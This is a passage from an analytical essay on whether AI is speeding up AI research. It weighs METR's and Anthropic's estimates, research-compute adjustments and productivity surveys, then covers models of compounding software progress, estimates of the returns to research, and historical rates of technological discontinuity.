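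The company's other statements are about how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the company's September claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and collaborates on about 90%. AI could lead a quarter of the work and still save little time if that quarter consisted of easy tasks that never delayed anyone.

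After METR published, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. OpenAI has made less specific claims. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards an AI researcher that it hopes to have by March 2028.

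### Faster researchers or more experiments?

The most serious challenge to the 80% concerns chips. METR rules out training compute, by which it means the computation that goes into training models. But as Jean-Stanislas Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain, the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Before it, companies use a great deal of computing power to run experiments at different scales, create artificial training data and train models they never release.

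Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute probably grew as AI helped more. Researchers who can write and test ideas faster need more chips for their experiments, so their company has a strong incentive to buy more. Once he includes the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

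software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by some factor and the company increases research compute by the same factor. Based on the exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% includes both, AI labour directly contributes 55% of 80%, or 44%.

The table shows what each share implies for AI's contribution to the pace of progress. It splits the acceleration multiplicatively, as before.

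| Total acceleration | AI's contribution at an 80% share | AI's contribution at a 44% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3.0 | 2.41 | 1.62 |

Because ideas get harder to find, research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than before. In the row for 1.9, Anthropic would need about two thirds more research compute than the old trend would have provided.

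The increase is entirely plausible, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown. But Tadepalli infers it from the company's incentives, and METR, which saw data on computing power in many areas, still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have helped to settle the disagreement.

Credit for the chips that run experiments is as hard to divide as credit for the chips that run AI assistants. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without AI should give AI more than 44% of the credit, since many of the new chips would have had nothing useful to do. Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulating research compute, and anyone deciding whether to do that should care more about the chips.

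Even if AI accounts for only 44% of an acceleration of 1.4 times, it makes progress about 16% faster than before, which is inconsistent with a strict no-feedback view. That is close to the speedup Greenblatt expects for the year, which Mowshowitz gives as between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

### From faster programmers to faster research

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. AI made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with the tools, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

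This result is old by the standards of AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR writes that METR could no longer run a proper randomised trial because developers had come to dislike working without AI so much. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so a trial without them would underestimate the benefit. METR instead surveyed engineers and researchers, who reported that AI made them about twice as productive on average.

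The trial still gives a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, and Anthropic's employees have reported large speed-ups. According to a LessWrong post, *wunan's Shortform*, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported speed-up of a factor of 2 among heavy users. By March 2026, the median in a company survey was 4. In October, users of the best internal model reported an average of about 12 in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

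Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa asks how much more research a person would get done if they produced eight times as much code and AI helped with nothing else.

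He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code. In the Cobb-Douglas model, where research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.83.

Kwa finds that the answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. His table expresses this as the elasticity of substitution, which is low when researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions and high when one can easily replace the other.

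| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets easier. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding more than 20 times faster, which frees most of their coding time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour produces the same eightfold increase. The two effects almost cancel out, and Davidson's elasticity of two thirds would also give about 2.8.

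The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is still worth as much. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the difficult parts, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had some tasks with AI allowed and some without added an estimated 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI, though the range of uncertainty was wide. If that applied at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would be 4.4-fold after adjusting for longer code, and researchers would be about twice as productive.

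Researchers may also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. His central estimate, allowing for these doubts, is about 2.5. He published it as his own opinion, which some colleagues at METR don't share.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks how a company can report a fourfold gain in productivity while its overall rate of progress falls well short of doubling. He suspects that the survey behind the fourfold figure mostly captured people's impressions. His own guess for April was that employees worked about 1.55 times as fast with AI's help.

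AI normally speeds up researchers' own work more than research overall, because researchers spend part of each project waiting for experiments. For example, if a project has six days of work and four days of waiting, and AI makes the work three times as fast, the project takes six days instead of ten. That is only 1.67 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula reflects the same limit. With research compute unchanged, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 makes software progress 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, times as fast. Doubling the pace of software progress requires a researcher speed-up of about 3.5. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern, since experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold despite a huge increase in AI use.

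Better software accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute in Epoch AI's data. If the same split holds at Anthropic, and AI speeds up only the software improvements, we can work out how much faster researchers would have to work to explain each estimate of AI's contribution.

| AI's contribution to overall progress | Required speed-up of software progress | Required speed-up of researchers |
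|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (44% of the acceleration) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.67 (80% of the acceleration) | 2.5 | 5.1 |

Kwa's estimate fits the lower share. For METR's 80% to be right, researchers must have been twice as productive as Kwa estimates, though still less than half as productive as they told METR. Timing could account for some of this difference, because Kwa used code from the second quarter and METR's conclusion is about October, after three further models. Code output per person had risen from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times, so another large increase by October is quite possible. The split between algorithms and training runs is also an industry average from earlier years, and Anthropic may now get more of its progress from algorithms.

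An overall research speed-up of 1.3 at Anthropic is therefore easier to defend than 1.7, and a figure close to 1 would be right only if most of the evidence were misleading in the same direction. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that AI contributes nothing to AI research. But if the speed-up stayed constant at 1.3, progress would be faster but still linear.

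## Does the speed-up compound or fade?

AI's help could give research a one-time boost, raise its pace permanently, or compound, with each advance speeding up the next. The outcome depends mainly on whether better software adds AI researchers faster than ideas get harder to find.

Forethought's 2025 analysis, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also built the 2023 model, illustrates this with AI researchers that write papers. At first there is one researcher, which writes a paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

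Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers rises by half with each doubling, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

### The condition for a runaway

Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The usual equation is:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

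Here k is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make research about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k · L^λ / A^β

Suppose a company's staff grows steadily, and AI doubles each researcher's effective labour but never gets any better at helping. Software improves about 1.5 times as fast at first, but researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, so growth falls back to its old rate. The lasting effect is a one-off gain that leaves software 2^(λ/β) times better than it would have been, or 2.3 times with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Because researchers reach harder problems sooner, AI also has to contribute more and more labour to hold the research speed-up at 1.3.

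If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, so:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. When effort grows steadily, r equals the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

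Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.933 times as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings then takes 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first doubling. With β = 0.7, r is 0.86 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last.

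The table shows both cases, and the borderline between them, if the first doubling takes a month.

| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 16-fold | 3.6 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 11 months | 20 months | 42 months |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first few months. Progress can still be very fast even if the speed-up fades. In another case that Forethought works out, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still gets about 30 times better in a little under a year.

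The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. Forethought's examples leave out the effort that researchers waste by working in parallel, which amounts to setting λ to 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 0.89 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about nine months instead of 15.

If r is below 1 but companies keep adding chips, software growth settles at a steady, higher rate. When AI does all the research and the stock of chips grows at a rate n, that rate is n·r/(1 − r), or 6n for r = 0.86. If people did the research and their number grew at the same rate n, software would improve at only 0.86n, so full automation would make software progress seven times as fast.

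### Why the model breaks before infinity

In the r = 1.2 column, the 101st doubling takes about 42 minutes, and by then software is 10^30 times better than at the start. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a model like this holds all the way to infinity. Its defenders claim only that it fits for a while, as exponential growth fits a population until food runs short.

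One reason the speed-up must fade is that AI will hit some kind of ceiling. There may be a best possible algorithm for a given chip, a best possible neural network, or too little data about the skills that matter. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero at the physical limit, but sees no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. If human-level AI arrives early, researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements, so r is more likely to be above 1 at that point.

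Some improvements run out much sooner. Tom Cunningham, Cheryl Wu and colleagues, whose model Naam used for his estimate, give the example of software that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each takes half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the software 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles the software's efficiency. A company's progress could therefore speed up while AI improved that process and then slow down again, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

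Ord's own argument is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while a real feedback loop has steps. An AI system designs a better one, somebody trains it, and only then can the new system start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, there can be only finitely many generations before any given date, and each makes a finite improvement, however large, so software can't become infinitely good in finite time.

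For growth to reach infinity by a finite date, the generations would have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If each takes half as long as the last, all of them together take twice as long as the first. If the tenth generation takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no such date.

Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a time, but not to head towards infinity at a finite date. He finds it plausible that growth would climb from the pace of human research towards a much higher, roughly constant pace, hold it for a while, and then level off. Rising growth rates alone wouldn't contradict this. A measure of AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would accelerate forever without becoming infinite.

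Whether the speed-up compounds may not matter much to people living through it. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Estimates of r

Economists estimate r from the years when people did the work, because nobody can observe r with AI doing all the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

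The estimates differ by field. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published an estimate below 1 for computer chess. Forethought relies most on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which uses the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for image recognition and language models, and Tadepalli has made a new estimate from the falling cost of running language models.

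| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of these ranges excludes 1. Epoch AI also has estimates for programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5), for learning Atari-style games from less data (1.6) and for linear programming (1.1), but these are less similar to an AI company's work.

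Forethought judges that the figure for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. It reaches this range by raising the measured figures, perhaps doubling them to account for methods that improve a model after its main training, and doubling them again for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Both adjustments are guesses, and they are the main reason the range starts at 1, since the measurements are centred not far above 1.

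Estimates of r depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, as a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows. It assumes that algorithms get three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple, which puts r at exactly 1. The same paper lists other published estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a finished system. If research inputs still triple, r would be 0.37 at the bottom of that range and 2.1 at the top.

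The growth of inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because nobody outside the company knows how large the share is. If it is now large, research effort is growing much faster than they assume, and the same progress implies a lower r.

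### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to a software-only runaway is that researchers learn by running experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving about 10% for final training runs.

Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and compute a weight of 0.45. If better software adds labour but leaves the supply of experiments unchanged, only the labour share feeds back, and a runaway requires 0.55 × r > 1, or r above about 1.8. Of the central estimates in the table, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is that high.

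Even this is generous if labour and compute are poor substitutes, as tasks are in Davidson's model with ρ below zero. Each further batch of AI researchers would then achieve less with the same chips, and no value of r would keep progress accelerating forever. Researchers don't know how well labour and compute substitute for each other. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how companies respond to the relative prices of staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

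Forethought's best reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms improved so much that a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The supply of experiments would then grow with A, just as labour does, and the condition would again be r > 1.

This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. There is some evidence that they can learn a lot. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and fine-tuning.

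But some improvements help only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and 1.5 times at small ones. If that pattern holds, past researchers kept finding improvements partly because each year's larger computers made new ones useful, and that source of improvements would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms have no effect until training compute catches up.

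For these reasons, Forethought lowers its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it leaves open whether the speed-up compounds or fades.

### Training the next model

Even if experiments were free, many of the improvements that AI researchers found would have to wait months for the next model.

Forethought replies that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose a training run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. A company could then train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, retraining delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it. Companies would also have a strong reason to choose shorter runs, since a model that took two months to train would be out of date on release.

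Ord doubts that training times can keep falling, which is the clearest disagreement between the two. But a minimum training time would keep progress manageable only if it were fairly long. Suppose each new model is built on software twice as good as the last. If training always takes three months, software gets 16 times better in a year, which is fast but not far from the recent growth in effective compute. If training always takes two weeks, 26 generations fit into a year and software gets 67 million times better, unless it hits a ceiling first. Either minimum prevents infinite progress in a finite time, but only the three-month minimum prevents an explosion in the ordinary sense.

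### Software, chip design and chip production

So far the chips have stayed fixed. AI's help with chip design and chip production adds two further loops.

Chip design has much better returns than software. Davidson's estimate that r is about 5 is based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though Forethought thinks it may be somewhat too high. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if AI did this research. Suppose the speed of chips doubles in two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

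In reality the researchers would spend most of that time waiting for factories to make the new chips. Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to today's most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. The chip-design loop therefore has high returns but takes much longer per generation than the software loop, whose returns are doubtful.

The chip-production loop needs no new ideas. AI earns money or controls robots, and that money or labor goes into building more factories and chips, which run more AI. A weak form already exists, since AI companies use their revenue to buy chips. The full loop is the slowest to start, and it could stall if the investment it needs grew beyond what the economy could fund.

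The loops can also sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of the software loop adds to that of the economic loops, through which AI pays for more compute and data. With invented numbers, a software loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.3 and 0.2 would total 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration. More chips would also relieve the shortage of experiments. But the total would depend on the slower economic loops, so the acceleration might take years to show.

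### How strong is the software loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that data on current AI systems can partly answer. When a model gets better, does it add enough research effort to produce the next improvement more quickly? The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

returns to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software

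They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set the returns to research at 1. For the last number, Epoch AI's data imply that the index rises by 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or by about 15 points for a factor of ten. So the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, about 0.154, which they round to 15%. Research effort therefore has to double about every 4.5 points, or every three and a half months at the recent pace of roughly 15 points a year.

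To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period found no clear productivity gain from AI. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, although they were describing another model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (0.087 in natural logs), and the strength of the loop is 0.56.

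Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was 1.55-fold, as Greenblatt guessed for April, the strength falls to 0.18, within the range that Naam's estimate implies. Either way, the loop was too weak over this period to sustain itself.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If research effort had doubled over only the last four points, the current figure would be 0.17 per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the number is probably rising. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before fits that view, but it would also fit a loop whose strength is rising and still well below 1.

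### More AI researchers or better ones?

In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research and distinguishes two kinds of improvement in AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. People do the remaining tasks, and extra work on one task does little to make up for a lack of work on another.

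So a runaway needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does an enormous amount of work on some tasks, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, companies spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each. For efficiency, he combines four estimates into growth of about 2.5 times a year. He compares this with the growth in staff at leading companies, about 2.4 times a year, and gets the r of 1.07 shown in the table above.

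Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. A company where people did 40% of the work would be down to 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the horizon to software, and gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

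Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges in 200,000 runs. Both values of r exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse happened. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

Efficiency is probably the more limiting factor. Its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. A runaway occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

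The high figure for capability is more doubtful than the simulation suggests. It depends on the assumptions that a research task is hard for AI mainly because it takes people a long time, and that real research has the same spread of task lengths as METR's tests. But choosing which problem to work on may take an expert only an hour and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

### Can AI judge which experiments to run?

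Good judgement would also weaken the objection about chips, since a researcher who picks better experiments needs to run fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI systems' judgement directly, using eight secret research problems on subjects such as curating training data and fine-tuning models. An AI system proposed experiments in words and interpreted the results, while a second system, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts tackled each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

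The main measure is how much less compute a system needs than the expert to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's o1, from 2024, needed about 14 times more than the expert. By this measure, the best systems' judgement doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

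But their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores rise quickly at the start of an attempt and slowly near the end, so a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving in compute. Which trend matters more for AI research depends on whether progress comes from reaching the next modest improvement sooner or from finding improvements that others would miss.

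Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the AI systems' chosen solutions and found no inventions new to the literature. The experts didn't produce any either, so this result partly reflects the problems. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems to make them more like real research, the AI systems' advantage fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The benchmark also supplies the problems, so it doesn't test the judgement needed to choose one.

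Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Since December 2025, judgement has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, which makes experiments 0.151 more productive per point. That is almost exactly the threshold of 0.154, but it counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on experiments. The rest comes from γ (gamma), the gain per point in the work that AI researchers do with a fixed amount of compute, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. The condition is:

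0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers > 0.154

If AI does all the research, a γ of about 0.21 is enough for a runaway under almost any division of the money. If people still get a third of the money and the rest is split equally between experiments and AI researchers, γ would have to be 0.31, just above that range. So the same rate of improvement in AI could cause a runaway at a fully automated company but not at one that still depends on people.

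Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their estimate in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone produces a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that judgement about experiments on one chip improves as fast as judgement about experiments on thousands. The 95% interval for the doubling also runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, and at 8.8 the contribution of judgement falls from 0.151 to 0.079.

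### Where the estimates disagree

Cunningham and colleagues find a loop well below the threshold, Tadepalli finds one right at it, and Jaffe and Sherburn find one that could pass it. All of them could be right about their own case, since much of the difference comes from who they assume does the research. The estimate of 9% describes companies where people still did most of it. Tadepalli describes the long run, as the share of work left to people shrinks towards zero, and Jaffe and Sherburn's most striking result assumes that it has reached zero.

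They disagree more about experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its 49% would fall if a shortage of chips held researchers back. Jaffe and Sherburn's evidence suggests a higher figure. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, so better judgement would strengthen what he considers the weaker link. The size of that effect depends on whether eight small, easily scored problems resemble the work of a large AI company.

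Ord's objection applies to all these calculations. They measure the loop over a limited range and extrapolate, but the returns could rise or fall just beyond that range. He treats a strength above 1 as weak evidence for an explosion and a strength below 1 as weak evidence against one. He would also want to know how quickly the strength is changing and how short the generation time can become.

The estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1, but in the short run the initial pace of progress may matter more. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months, about the pace Forethought estimated for 2025. Software then gets only about four times better in the first year. If r is 0.86 but the first doubling takes one month, software gets about 500 times better in that year, even though progress slows throughout.

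## Do technologies and AI systems jump?

All of these estimates assume AI progresses through small improvements. The single-insight scenario requires a jump, so it would help to know how often technologies have jumped and whether AI ever has.

### Jumps in past technologies

The best evidence about other technologies comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group wanted to know whether AI was likely to jump on the way to human level.

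AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers deliberately looked for leaps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They kept cases for which they could find data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the energy of particle accelerators and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

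AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose the best machine produced 600 units five years ago, output had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new machine produces 800. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years, and only five have passed, so the new machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts a lead of more than 10 years as a discontinuity and more than 100 years as a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

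The project found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends, but most were in data too noisy or sparse to be convincing. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
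| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
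| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-based ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year, and theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 K, and in 1987 a related one that worked at 93 K. That 58 K increase took one year instead of the 141 it would have taken at the old rate, which put the new material 140 years ahead of the trend.

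The record then kept rising at 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the old rate. This is a common pattern. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. So a jump in AI might well be the start of a faster trend, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Some of the jumps happened when a gradually improving technology passed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. The speed of crossing jumped as soon as aeroplanes had the range. AI Impacts gives the speed of the first non-stop flight, in 1919, as 106 knots, around four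 times that of the record-holding liner.

Given when missiles first crossed the Atlantic, they had to cause a jump in the speed of crossing it. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can only cross the ocean if it starts out at around 7,000 knots. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Discontinuities were also more common in measures that weren't the main point of the technology. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years.

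Even the atomic bomb may not have been a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, even without counting most of the Manhattan Project's cost. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and can find many small ones.

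*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons why a technology might jump anyway. Few people may be working on it, so one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did. Or the technology may not work at all until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb. The first reason can't explain a jump in mainstream AI, where companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could explain one in a neglected approach such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithms.

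### What the base rate can show

In AI Impacts' data, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. At that rate, AI would have about a 1% chance of one over ten years. The rate should be too high for a typical technology, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. They describe their results as a loose upper bound.

But the same data give a chance of 1.4% for each new data point. If AI systems set two new records a year, the chance over ten years is about 25%. Nobody knows whether years or records are the right unit for AI, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 25.

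A bigger problem is that years of progress are a poor measure of a jump's size in a fast-moving field. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7 times a year, so a lead of ten years would be a factor of about 20 billion. An insight worth four orders of magnitude would cross Davidson's whole gap between 20% and 100% of tasks overnight, but it would be just under four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about the single-insight scenario, which requires a jump of far fewer years.

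The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following an accelerating curve, and compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. If feedback is bending the AI trend upward, forecasters who extend a straight line will mistake smooth acceleration for jumps.

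The project included two AI trends and found no discontinuity in either. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008 four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier competitors, although there was very little earlier data to compare it with.

### A benchmark that leapt

AI scores have jumped more recently. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing it, reports that people can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

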